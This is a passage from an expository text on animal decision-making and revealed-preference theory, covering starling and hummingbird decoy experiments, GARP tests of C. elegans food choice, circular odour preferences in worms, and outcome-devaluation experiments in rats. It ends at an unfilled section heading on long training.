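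They tested this with starlings and two main options, one with more food and one with a shorter wait. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting (for example, 5 units after 10 seconds and 2 units after 4 seconds). If the 60 seconds between trials are included, the larger reward in this example gives 0.071 units per second and the quicker one 0.031. The birds also met one of two decoys, each of which gave only 0.25 units per second of waiting. One decoy offered a large amount after a long delay and the other a small amount after a short delay, so birds trained with the larger decoy ate more overall.

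The experimenters gave the birds extra food, without decoys, to imitate each decoy's effect on intake. The birds preferred the larger reward more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.01). With decoys and no control for intake, six starlings' preferences shifted in the same direction, though the shift was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). For another six, the experimenters used extra food to cancel the difference in intake and detected no shift (p = 0.68).

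These results support the hunger explanation, but the comparison between the two groups of six birds is weak evidence. A p-value of 0.06 in one group and 0.68 in the other does not show that the groups differ, and with so few birds the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the decoys themselves. The timing of the shift is more persuasive, because when intake was uncontrolled, the preference for the larger reward grew faster over a session with the poorer decoy than with the richer one (p = 0.006), as expected if the difference in hunger was building up.

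Schuck-Paim and colleagues proposed that an extra unit of food is worth more to a bird with low reserves. If fitness rose with the square root of reserves, for example, a bird with 4 units would gain 0.55 more fitness from eating 5 units than from eating 2, while a bird with 20 units would gain only 0.31 more. The hungrier bird loses more by choosing the smaller reward, so it should choose that reward less often.

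They thought hunger might also explain some earlier results. In one study of grey jays, birds that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward than birds that had collected about 62. In a hummingbird study with a different set of flowers, the two main flowers yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules per second and the decoy 59.5. A bird that split its visits equally between the main flowers would lower its average yield by roughly 6% if it switched a fifth of its visits to the decoy.

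Hunger is a less convincing explanation for the reversal that Hurly and Oseen found. All their flowers held 30 microlitres on average, so adding the high-variance flower made the birds' food more variable but no scarcer. Hunger also doesn't easily explain the results with the sweet and large flowers. Both decoys contained about the same amount of sugar (volume times concentration), yet they shifted the birds' preferences in opposite directions. Differences in drinking time or water intake might account for some of this, but the ranking rule explains it more directly. Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not claim that changes of state explain every inconsistency in animal choice.

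### Rescuing a utility function without emptying it

As in Allais's case, redescribing the options would remove the hummingbirds' contradiction, but also most of the description's content. A medium-variance flower next to a high-variance flower would count as one option, and the same flower without that neighbour as another. Three flower types can appear in three pairs and one set of three, which makes nine combinations of a flower and a set. If the observer can assign a separate utility to each combination, every possible pattern of favourites fits, so no choice could count against the description.

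Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, made a general version of this criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977). If an economist defines people's interests by whatever they choose, then anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility by definition, whether they are an egoist or an altruist. Sen later argued that even consistency cannot be judged from choices alone, without knowing something about what the chooser is trying to do. A guest might take a mango from a basket with many mangoes and a single apple, but take an apple when there are equal numbers of each. These choices look inconsistent unless the observer knows that the guest prefers apples but thinks it rude to take the last of anything.

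The politeness explanation is informative because it predicts other choices. The guest should also leave the last biscuit, and should take the apple if a second one arrives. An explanation based on hunger can also make such predictions. Schuck-Paim and colleagues could feed the birds and see whether their preference changed. If they had inferred hunger only from the choices it was meant to explain, they would have relabelled the inconsistency without explaining it.

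Even when a bird's state has been measured, the theory has to specify which way its preference should move. Yellow-eyed juncos, a small songbird, were given a choice between a constant and a variable number of seeds. They chose the constant option when they could expect to eat more than they needed, and the variable one when they could not. Gambling makes sense for a bird that would starve on the average amount, because it might get more. In rufous hummingbirds, however, Cognition in the Wild's *Risk Sensitivity* (2015) reports that poor rewards before or during a test make the birds avoid variability more. If biologists can attribute both more and less gambling to hunger after the event, the explanation risks becoming empty.

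The biologist Andrew Hurly proposed a model in 2003 that avoids this problem by adding a second threshold. A bird below the lower threshold starves, and one above the higher threshold has enough energy to reproduce. Suppose starving is worth 0, surviving 0.6 and reproducing 1, and a bird needs 15 microlitres of nectar to survive and 35 to reproduce. A flower that always gives 30 microlitres is worth 0.6. One that is equally likely to give 20 or 40 is worth 0.8, because the bird always survives and reproduces half the time. One that is equally likely to give nothing or 60 is worth 0.5. This ranking matches the hummingbirds' choices among three flowers. A hungrier bird that needs 10 microlitres more to reach each threshold should instead prefer the constant flower, because it would now starve half the time on the flower that gives 20 or 40.

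Klassen (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Rufous Hummingbirds (Selasphorus rufus)*, tested the model in two field experiments. The first varied the average amount of nectar for ten birds, and the second varied the length of the flowers' tubes, and so the effort of feeding, for nine. As the model predicted, the birds preferred variable flowers when conditions were good and constant flowers when conditions were poor. This gives the added threshold some independent support. But the model does not explain why the ranking differed between pairs and sets of three, since the average reward was the same in both.

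### Why biologists expect maximising at all

Biologists keep looking for a consistent currency after results like these because natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist, has tried to define the link between selection and maximising exactly. He compares equations for changes in gene frequencies with a description of an agent that chooses, from the traits available to it, those that maximise its inclusive fitness. According to his theorems, every individual behaves as this agent would if and only if selection has nothing to change and no available alternative would spread.

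This describes a population in which selection has no differences left to act on. It does not guarantee that any real population reaches that state, and genetics can prevent it. In places with malaria, for example, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are healthier than people with two copies or none, but two parents with one copy each cannot reliably pass that combination on to all their children.

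The philosopher Samir Okasha examined the analogy in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He calls treating an evolved organism as if it had goals and strategies "agential thinking", and argues that it makes sense only if the organism's traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. Some genes break this condition by getting into more than half of an animal's sperm, even though they reduce its fertility. No single goal then describes all the animal's traits, because some work against others.

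Even when the condition holds, selection may favour something other than the highest expected number of offspring. Suppose good and bad years alternate and affect every bird of a given type alike. One type leaves 2 offspring per bird every year, while another leaves 1 in bad years and 3.5 in good ones. The variable type has the higher average, 2.25, but over two years its numbers multiply by 3.5, while those of the steady type multiply by 4. Selection therefore favours the steady type, and an observer who assumed that birds maximise their expected number of offspring would wrongly conclude that the steady birds were making a mistake.

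Bateson says that economic irrationality in animals "in no way threatens" the view that they are biologically rational, because behavioural ecologists assume this and do not test it. The assumption is a reasonable basis for research because it leads biologists to propose specific currencies that can fail when tested, as efficiency did with the starlings. But if biologists explained every failure by assuming some unknown benefit to fitness, the approach would come close to what Sen complained of.

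### Rules of thumb and the behavioural gambit

Selection acts on the mechanisms that produce choices, not on each choice separately, so an animal may err in unfamiliar conditions, just as Friedman's billiard player might on a table with a warped cushion. Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau (2013) gave the name "behavioural gambit" to the assumption that biologists can predict behaviour without considering the psychological mechanism behind it. The name echoes Grafen's "phenotypic gambit", the similar assumption that biologists can ignore the details of genetics. McNamara and Houston had argued in 2009 that biologists should instead ask which mechanisms would evolve in a complex environment. They expected fairly simple rules that perform well overall but sometimes fail in the laboratory.

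The behavioural ecologist David Stephens and his colleagues studied an example in blue jays. Suppose a jay always takes the option that gives the most food per second until the next meal. An experimenter offers it 2 units of food after 5 seconds or 4 units after 20 seconds, with 60 seconds between trials. The jay takes the smaller meal, because 2/5 is greater than 4/20. But it would get more food over the whole cycle by taking the larger meal, which yields 4 units every 80 seconds instead of 2 every 65.

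Now suppose the jay meets the same amounts and times in a patch of food. It travels for 60 seconds, finds 2 units after another 5, and can either stay 15 seconds for 2 more or leave for a new patch. Staying gives 2/15 of a unit per second until the next meal, and leaving gives 2/65. A jay following the same rule now stays, which is better in the long run. The researchers found that jays did better in the patch version than when they chose between the two rewards at the start. Animals in the wild often decide whether to leave a patch, so the short-sighted rule may serve them well there.

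Something similar may be true of the hummingbirds. Bateson observes that animals seldom face a simultaneous choice between mutually exclusive options, although a hummingbird may sometimes compare two clumps of flowers. The economists' tests of consistency use such simultaneous choices. A rule that compares flowers with their neighbours could therefore do a wild hummingbird very little harm and still produce the reversals that researchers found. To find out, researchers would need to identify the rule and measure how well it performs among real flowers, rather than observe more choices between artificial ones.

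## The nematode worm: a utility maximiser with 302 neurons

The rule behind a choice should be easier to identify in an animal with a much smaller brain than a bird's. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria in rotting fruit and stems. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have identified every one and mapped their connections. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, argue that this makes the worm well suited to explaining decisions cell by cell.

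In 2019 two research groups reported that the worm's preferences among odours sometimes break basic rules of consistency. In 2023 a third group reported that the worm's choices between foods pass a standard economic test for utility maximisation. All three groups also studied the neurons involved, so we can ask why the worm passes one test but sometimes fails the others.

### The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference

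Economists usually observe which baskets of goods people buy at various prices on a limited budget. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests whether a set of such purchases could come from someone who maximises a utility function. It assumes that more of a good is always better than less. Without that assumption, a function that gave every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.

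Suppose someone goes shopping twice, with a budget of 8 each time. On the first trip, oranges cost 2 and apples cost 1, and the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On the second trip, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

| Basket | Cost on the first trip | Cost on the second trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges, 2 apples | 8 (bought) | 7 |
| 2 oranges, 3 apples | 7 | 8 (bought) |

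On the first trip, the shopper could have bought the second basket for 7 and spent the remaining 1 on another apple. Since more is better, the first basket must have a higher utility than the second. By the same reasoning about the second trip, the second basket must have a higher utility than the first. No utility function can satisfy both conditions.

GARP extends this to chains of purchases. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other was affordable. If a chain of such preferences leads from basket X to basket Y, GARP requires that the shopper never bought Y when X cost strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that a finite set of purchases meets this kind of condition if and only if some utility function that increases with every good fits them all. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough, because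 any chain that breaks the axiom contains a pair that breaks it directly.

A shopper either passes or fails GARP, but Afriat's efficiency index measures how bad a failure is. The calculation multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a basket as affordable only if it fits within the reduced budget. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the example, each rejected basket cost 7 out of a budget of 8, so the contradiction disappears when e falls to 7/8, and the index is 0.875. The shopper behaved like someone willing to waste up to 12.5% of the budget. Had the rejected baskets cost 7.90, the index would have been about 0.99, and the inconsistency might be attributed to carelessness. Researchers have used the index to measure how frontal lobe damage affects people's choices, and to compare children of different mathematical ability.

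### Two kinds of bacteria

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) used two species of bacteria as the goods that worms chose between. Worms grow somewhat faster on *Comamonas* (0.50 per day) than on *Bacillus simplex* (0.43 per day). A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle at the boundary between two streams of liquid, one carrying each species. The worm's head was free to swing between the streams, much as it does when the worm crawls. A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its throat, and each contraction is called a pump. Electrodes detected the pumps, and the researchers counted how many the worm made in each stream over 12 minutes.

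Pumps serve as money in this experiment. Diluting a food acts like a price rise, because the worm must pump more often to swallow the same number of bacteria. Each pump can be made in only one stream, so the worm faces a trade-off like that of a shopper on a budget. Worms differed a good deal in how much they pumped, so the researchers set each worm's total to 1 and recorded the share made in each food stream. For example, if *Comamonas* has a density of 1 and *Bacillus* a density of 3, a worm that makes 60% of its pumps in the *Comamonas* stream gets 0.6 units of *Comamonas* and 1.2 of *Bacillus*.

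The experiment tested 203 worms on seven pairs of food densities, each giving a different budget line. About half the worms had been trained by spending the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and the rest had eaten only ordinary laboratory bacteria. At equal densities both groups preferred *Comamonas*, but the trained worms preferred it more strongly. Both groups made a larger share of their pumps in the *Comamonas* stream as it became relatively denser, and most of their pumps in the *Bacillus* stream when *Comamonas* was very dilute. Neither group's choices violated GARP.

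The test was easy to pass, though. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser who divided its pumps at random would pass on these seven budget lines 87% of the time, but only 6% of the time on a set of 11 lines that economists have used with people. The researchers did not test worms on those 11 lines. Instead, they fitted a curve to the seven results, used it to predict worms' choices on the 11 lines, and found that the predicted choices would pass at least 98% of the time, even allowing for sampling error.

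The choices tested were also group averages, because each worm was given only one pair of food densities. This kept the worms from filling up during the experiment, but it means nobody has shown that any individual worm's choices are consistent.

### Why a simple rule passes the test

Katzen and colleagues then proved that a chooser satisfies GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a food when that food becomes relatively cheaper. The shopper in the example broke this rule by spending 6 out of 8 on oranges when they were expensive and 2 out of 8 when they were cheap.

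The rule prevents contradictions between the choices made on any two budgets. Suppose that *Comamonas* takes relatively fewer pumps to obtain on the second budget. If one budget allows more of both foods than the other, the choices cannot contradict each other, because the mixture chosen on the larger budget was not available on the smaller one. Otherwise the two budget lines cross. The first mixture is then available on the second budget only if it contains at least as much *Comamonas* as the mixture at the crossing point, and the second is available on the first budget only if it contains no more than that. A contradiction therefore requires the first mixture to contain more *Comamonas* than the second. But a worm that follows the rule spends at least as large a share of its pumps on *Comamonas* in the second case, and each of those pumps brings in more of it, so the second mixture must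 contain more *Comamonas* and no contradiction can arise.

A chooser can break the rule and still be consistent. For example, someone who buys left and right shoes separately and wants equal numbers of each will spend a larger share of their budget on left shoes when left shoes become more expensive. The worms did follow the rule, which explains why their predicted choices did so well on the stricter test.

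The proof also shows how easily an animal can satisfy GARP in this device. A worm that ignored the food and swung its head evenly from side to side would make half of its pumps in each stream at every density, and so satisfy GARP. An observer could describe it as maximising the amount of *Comamonas* multiplied by the amount of *Bacillus*, since an even split makes that product as large as possible. Groups of worms that each chose at random would look similar, because their shares would average close to half. The 6% figure assumes a single random choice on each line, so it probably understates how often averages over many random worms would satisfy GARP.

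The real worms were clearly not indifferent to the food, because their choices depended on its species and density and on their own experience. This dependence is better evidence than the absence of violations that they value foods differently.

### The fitted utility function

Katzen and colleagues also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers, called the constant elasticity of substitution function. For an amount x of *Comamonas* and y of *Bacillus*, it is

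U = (βx^ρ + (1 − β)y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number β is the weight on *Comamonas*, and ρ describes how readily one food replaces the other. If ρ is 1, the foods are perfect substitutes, like black and blue pens, and the chooser should take only the food that is better value. If ρ is lower, the chooser has more reason to mix them. Both β and ρ rose with training.

Let f be the share of pumps the worm makes in the *Comamonas* stream, and D the density of *Comamonas* divided by that of *Bacillus*. For ρ below 1, utility is highest when

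f/(1 − f) = [β/(1 − β)]^(1/(1 − ρ)) × D^(ρ/(1 − ρ))

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 2.25 × D, so the worm should make 69% of its pumps in the *Comamonas* stream when the densities are equal and 43% when *Bacillus* is three times as dense. The function therefore reproduces the worms' shift away from their preferred food when it was scarce enough relative to the alternative.

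It fitted both groups well, but this is not separate evidence that worms have a utility function, because the S-shaped curve that the researchers had already fitted to the worms' shares also makes f/(1 − f) equal to a constant multiplied by a power of D. The two formulas describe the same family of curves, even though one reads like a description of a consumer weighing up goods and the other like a description of a response to a stimulus.

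The function also doesn't identify a currency like the starlings' net rate of energy gain, and the obvious candidates don't fit the worms' behaviour. A worm that maximised the amount it ate should stay in the denser stream. So should a worm that maximised growth, calculated as growth rate times density, unless the densities are within about 16% of each other. The worms nearly always ate some of both. They may benefit from a mixed diet or from checking whether better food has appeared on the other side, or they may be unable to stop swinging their heads.

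### From smell to head movement

The worms pumped at almost the same rate in both foods, so their choices depended on how long the head stayed in each stream. It stayed longer in the preferred food because the worm bent further towards that side. Freely crawling worms steer towards attractive smells in the same way, which biologists call klinotaxis. A worm detects these smells only at the front of its head. According to Haley and Chalasani, it probably works out which side smells stronger by comparing the smell from one moment to the next as its head sweeps from side to side.

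Twelve pairs of sensory neurons respond to bacteria. Katzen and colleagues recorded from one type, AWC, which becomes active when food disappears. It responded more strongly to the removal of *Comamonas* than of *Bacillus*. It also responded when *Bacillus* replaced *Comamonas*, even though food was present throughout, and training strengthened this response. Earlier researchers had found that artificially activating AWC cuts a head bend short. Plausibly, when the head swings into the worse food, AWC becomes active and the head turns back sooner.

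AWC's activity did not rise and fall with the utility of the mixture the worms chose, as it should have if AWC carried a utility signal. It also showed no significant correlation with the worms' preference for *Comamonas* or with many other economic quantities, such as the value of each food on offer. The response was largest when the two foods were about equally dense, and so hardest to tell apart by density. The recordings are limited because the worms were immobilised and not feeding, and each food arrived for two seconds at a time regardless of how much the worms liked it.

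Katzen and colleagues propose a model that also involves the other sensory neurons. Some become active when a smell fades, shortening the bend, while others become active when it strengthens, extending the bend. If their combined effect increases steadily with the relative density of a food, the worm will spend more time in that food as its relative density rises and, by the proof, will satisfy GARP. AWC's own response rises and then falls, so the other neurons would have to compensate for it. Nobody had recorded from all of them during such choices, so the model remains a proposal.

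Training seems to depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning in many animals. Mutant worms with very little dopamine had a weaker preference for *Comamonas* on ordinary plates, and a day of training with both foods did not strengthen it. They had spent as much time on food as normal worms, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the result. Mutants with defects in AWC and one other type of sensory neuron still preferred *Comamonas*, but training had no detectable effect on them either. Training therefore appears to change the fitted utility function partly by changing the worm's sense of smell.

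The paper's referees doubted that the worm's task closely resembled shopping. One suggested that the worms might be following the concentration of a single attractive odour, in which case the experiment would work equally well with one species of bacteria at two dilutions. Katzen and colleagues replied with a chemical analysis that identified five compounds, three of which came only from *Bacillus*. They also showed that worms raised on one species pump more slowly when they first meet the other, so worms can tell the two apart. This does not prove that worms use the difference when steering, and the referee still considered the single-odour explanation possible.

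Another referee objected that people in GARP experiments choose a basket once, whereas a worm makes a long series of small movements. This is a fairly weak criticism of the as-if claim, because economists also apply GARP to what households consume over months. The objection matters more for an account of the mechanism, because the worm never encounters the seven sets of mixtures that the analysis treats as its options, and nothing in the proposed circuit compares one mixture with another.

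### Three odours in a circle

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) tested worms on smells and salts instead of food. They used various doses of seven attractive chemicals, plus a neutral liquid, which gave 28 options and 378 possible pairs. For each pair, they put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with the two options at the edges. A paralysing agent stopped each worm where it arrived. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms favoured whichever option had attracted more worms when tested against the neutral liquid, as a utility function would predict.

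But the worms' preferences among three odours were circular. They preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The pattern held over 14 days of experiments. No utility function fits these choices, because each odour would need a higher utility than itself.

A group's majority preferences can be circular even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one worm ranks three odours A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them chose diacetyl the second time, so they were not a separate group with its own fixed ranking.

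It is harder to say how often circles occur, because the results were clear enough to classify only 351 of the 3,276 possible sets of three from the 28 options. Of these, 243 contained three different chemicals, and about seven of the 243 (3%) were full circles. Others were milder violations of transitivity, which depend on how strong each preference is. If 60% of worms choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, strong transitivity requires at least 70% to choose A over C, moderate transitivity at least 60%, and weak transitivity at least half. Iwanir and colleagues estimated that roughly 10–15% of cases were intransitive overall, but warned that this share depends heavily on which chemicals and doses the experimenter includes. Violations were more common when all three options were odours than when some were salts, which suggested that they arise when stimuli share sensory neurons.

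The researchers traced the circle to the way one odour changes the response to another. When they filled the dish with a moderate amount of diacetyl, trimethylthiazole went from attracting worms to repelling them, but filling the dish with trimethylthiazole did not make diacetyl less attractive. Such interference can produce a circle only if it is stronger in one direction, because equal effects would cancel out.

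Both odours act on a pair of sensory neurons called AWA. Worms with defective AWA neurons avoided trimethylthiazole even without diacetyl present, so trimethylthiazole seems to have a repellent effect that AWA normally outweighs. Diacetyl reduced AWA's response to trimethylthiazole. In mutants that lacked AWA's receptor for diacetyl, trimethylthiazole remained attractive with or without diacetyl. Iwanir and colleagues concluded that diacetyl, acting through this receptor, weakens the attraction to trimethylthiazole but not the repulsion. This does not fully explain why trimethylthiazole also reduced AWA's response to diacetyl without making diacetyl less attractive. Diacetyl may have no repellent effect for AWA to outweigh.

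### When a third odour changes the choice

The same interference led Iwanir and colleagues to two further violations. With a neutral liquid as the third option, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the neutral liquid, only about 10% of worms chose it, but about twice as many now chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol. This reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the hummingbirds' choices did when a third flower changed their ranking.

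It also breaks regularity, the principle that adding an option should never increase the share of choosers who take an existing one. A new café may draw customers away from two old ones, but it should not leave either of them with more customers. Diacetyl's share rose from roughly a third to more than half when trimethylthiazole was added as a third odour.

Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, found that such effects depend on which neurons detect which odours. In most of their tests, a third odour did not change the worms' preference between the other two. But when the third odour acted on a neuron that detected the preferred odour but not the less preferred one, the preference weakened and sometimes reversed.

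Their explanation is that a neuron's response to one odour shrinks when another odour also acts on it. In a simplified version, the response to an odour is its strength divided by 1 plus the total strength of all the odours acting on that neuron. Suppose odour A has a strength of 4 and odour B, which acts on a different neuron, has a strength of 2. The responses are 4/5 = 0.8 and 2/3 = 0.67, so the worm prefers A. If odour C, with a strength of 2, also acts on A's neuron, the response to A falls to 4/7 = 0.57, and the worm prefers B.

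As with the hummingbirds, the third option might instead have given the worms useful information. For example, the two odours together might signal bad food in nature. Cohen and colleagues tested this by mixing the third odour with the preferred one in a single spot. The mixture attracted more worms than the preferred odour alone, so the worms were probably not avoiding a bad combination.

### How one species can pass and fail

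The circular preferences that Iwanir and colleagues found refute the claim that worms maximise one utility function over everything they can smell, but not the narrower claim about *Comamonas* and *Bacillus*.

Part of the explanation is that Katzen and colleagues always offered the same two foods. If the smell of one alters the response to the other, it does so on every budget line, and the fitted curve includes the effect. In the comparisons among three odours, the background odour changes each time. A circular preference also requires at least three options, with a different pair present in each choice, and the feeding device never presented such choices. To look for the same kind of inconsistency with the feeding device, experimenters would need to add a third species of bacteria and test each pair separately.

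The worms were also doing different things. In the feeding device they sat in their food and ate for 12 minutes. In the dishes they had nothing to eat, and the paralysing agent stopped them when they arrived. Katzen and colleagues limit their claim to head steering and say it may not extend to other parts of foraging, such as random turns or slowing down on food. Iwanir and colleagues acknowledge that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the worm's natural surroundings. A worm in a rotting apple may rarely meet the combinations that make its choices circular, though too little is known about its life in the wild to be sure.

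### Food that is harder to eat

A later experiment from the laboratory that ran the feeding study was a better test of the as-if approach, because the researchers made predictions in advance. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, used an antibiotic to make *Comamonas* cells grow into long filaments. Worms pumped just as fast on these as on normal cells but stored less fat, which suggests they got less food from each pump. The researchers found no difference between the two kinds of cell in nutrient content or in how well they attracted worms from a distance.

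The researchers then put normal cells in one arm of a small T-shaped maze and long cells in the other. At equal densities, about 55% of the worms on food were on the normal cells after an hour. When the long cells were twice as dense, about 58% were on the long cells. At one and a half times the density, the worms were indifferent. If value is proportional to density, the extra effort had reduced the value of the long cells to two-thirds that of normal cells. The same factor should make worms indifferent between normal cells at a density of 2 and long cells at 3, and between normal cells at 0.5 and long cells at 0.75. The researchers detected no preference in either case.

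These predictions succeeded, though finding no preference is less impressive when the preferences are this small. It is also unclear whether the worms respond to effort. They pumped equally fast on both foods, so they worked equally hard each second but got less from the long cells. A worm that responded only to its rate of intake would have the same indifference points. The starling experiment could separate these possibilities because flying uses more energy per second than walking.

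Millet and colleagues filmed single worms and found that they entered patches of long cells and patches of normal cells at the same rate, but left the long cells sooner. Worms that leave poor patches sooner than good ones will gradually collect on the better food, even if no worm compares the two arms of the maze.

Dopamine's role in this is unclear. Mutants without one type of dopamine receptor had no preference between the two kinds of cell, but mutants with very little dopamine behaved like normal worms.

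Another recent foraging study, *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, found that worms often pass up patches of food, even when the dish has only one. It likens this to delayed gratification, in which an animal gives up a meal now for a better one later. But the worm might behave the same way without expecting anything, if its tendency to leave a patch depends on that patch and on its recent meals.

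### Is there a utility in the worm?

The worm has a utility function in a weak sense. For two foods in the feeding device, a function with two fitted numbers summarises what groups of worms do at many densities, and it changes with training in an intelligible way. If having a utility function only requires that such a summary exists, the worm has one, but so does the imaginary worm that ignores its food.

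A stronger sense would require an internal state that increases with the value of each option, whatever the food, and determines the choice. Nobody has found one in the worm. AWC's activity does not meet this requirement, and the steering model and the patch-leaving account both work without such a state. It might still exist in neurons further from the senses or in the combined activity of many neurons. Haley and Chalasani report that recordings from much of the brain predict a worm's movements better than recordings from any single neuron.

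The steering model also makes predictions that the utility function cannot. If experimenters added an odour to one stream without changing the bacteria, the utility function would predict no change in behaviour, because it includes only amounts of food. The steering model would predict a shift in the worm's head bends if the odour acted on the right neurons.

Cohen and colleagues have already run tests of this kind. The two AWC neurons normally detect different odours, and most of the inconsistencies had involved only one of them. The model implied that a third odour should interfere more strongly in mutants with two copies of that neuron and none of the other, and the mutants' preferences did reverse at lower concentrations. The model also predicted that normal worms would show a weak inconsistency through the other AWC neuron for an untested combination of odours. When the researchers tested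 it, the third odour significantly weakened the worms' preference at the highest concentration.

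## Rats pressing a lever: telling a goal from a habit

Biologists needed recordings from the worm's neurons and mutants with altered cells to explain its choices, but sometimes changing an animal's circumstances is enough to distinguish two internal processes. The best-known example is a hungry rat that presses a lever for food. It may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, or because pressing has produced food so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit, so "goal-directed" here refers to the internal process. While the food keeps coming, both processes can produce the same presses, and one utility function describes both.

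### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated goal-directed pressing from habit with a method now known as outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe how to create such an aversion. A rat eats sucrose pellets, and then an injection of lithium chloride makes it ill. After several pairings, it eats fewer pellets.

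Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

The test had to be run without food because, if pressing had delivered the spoiled pellets, any rat could have learned from the results to stop. Without them, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions to know to stop, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The illness also had to be kept away from the lever, because a rat that fell ill while pressing might come to dislike pressing itself.

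Using a second food gave both groups the same experience of illness, so neither a general loss of appetite nor a fear of the apparatus could explain the difference. A weaker aversion in the control group was also an unlikely explanation, because later tests, in which the rats could relearn to press for food, showed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, the rats received the two foods on separate days, and in the second, the foods alternated strictly within each session. The second version makes it hard to argue that the rats had just come to dislike the sessions in which they had earned the food paired with illness.

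### A stored value and a recomputed value

Two simple learners show what the result rules out. Suppose every press earns a pellet worth 1, and each learner presses whenever it assigns pressing a value above 0.

The first learner stores a single number, V, for the value of pressing. V starts at 0, and after each press it moves a tenth of the way towards the reward r that the press brought:

V ← V + 0.1 × (r − V)

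After 50 rewarded presses, V is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 0.995. The first learner keeps no record of what the reward was. The second learner stores two numbers, the probability p that a press produces a pellet and the value u of a pellet. Each time it meets the lever, it multiplies them to get the value of pressing. By the end of training p and u are both 1, so that value is also 1.

Now the experimenter spoils the pellets while the lever is absent, and their value drops to −1. When the lever returns, the second learner, which has changed u to −1, calculates 1 × −1 = −1 and doesn't press. The first learner has had no chance to change V, which is still 0.995, so it presses, even though it would refuse to eat the pellet. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the experiment with the same pellet values, 1 and −1.

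If the test delivered spoiled pellets, the first learner's V would fall below 0 after seven presses, and the experimenter might mistake it for the second learner. With no food, V falls more slowly, to 0.48 after seven presses, and it falls in the same way whichever food the experimenter has spoiled. The evidence is therefore the difference between the groups, and a decline in pressing during the test shows very little. Adams and Dickinson's result excludes the first learner as a complete account of their rats, but the rats may have used both processes, since they pressed less without necessarily stopping.

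Both learners maximise food during training and would count as rational in the economists' sense. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) points out that this sense is so broad that it could apply to a digestive system. The devaluation test is more informative because it changes the food's value, the one thing the two learners treat differently.

### Tasting the food again

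Later experiments showed that a rat's desire for food can itself be out of date. In a 1991 study by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session, and an injection then made them ill. They pressed less in the test only if they had tasted the sucrose again after the illness. The rat has to discover by eating or drinking that it no longer likes the food, which Balleine and Dickinson called incentive learning. In the second learner, u is also a stored number, and illness alone does not update it.

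The psychologist Robert Rescorla obtained a different result. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. They did less of the action that had earned that food, even though they hadn't tasted it again. But his rats could reach the food tray directly, whereas Balleine and Dickinson's had to push a panel after pressing the lever. Their rats had also pushed the panel less without a second taste, so perhaps rats don't need one to cut back on whichever action comes just before the food.

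Balleine and colleagues tested this with a chain of two actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sucrose, eight rats immediately received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sucrose. During that session, both groups had averaged about six first actions and seven second actions a minute. In a test without food the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did (F(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second.

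So the same rat can act as if the sucrose is spoiled when it performs one action, and as if it is still good when it performs the action before it. An observer who watched only the earlier action might call it a habit, even though tasting the sucrose once more would change it. Persistent pressing after devaluation is therefore weaker evidence of a habit than reduced pressing is of a goal.

### The effect of long training

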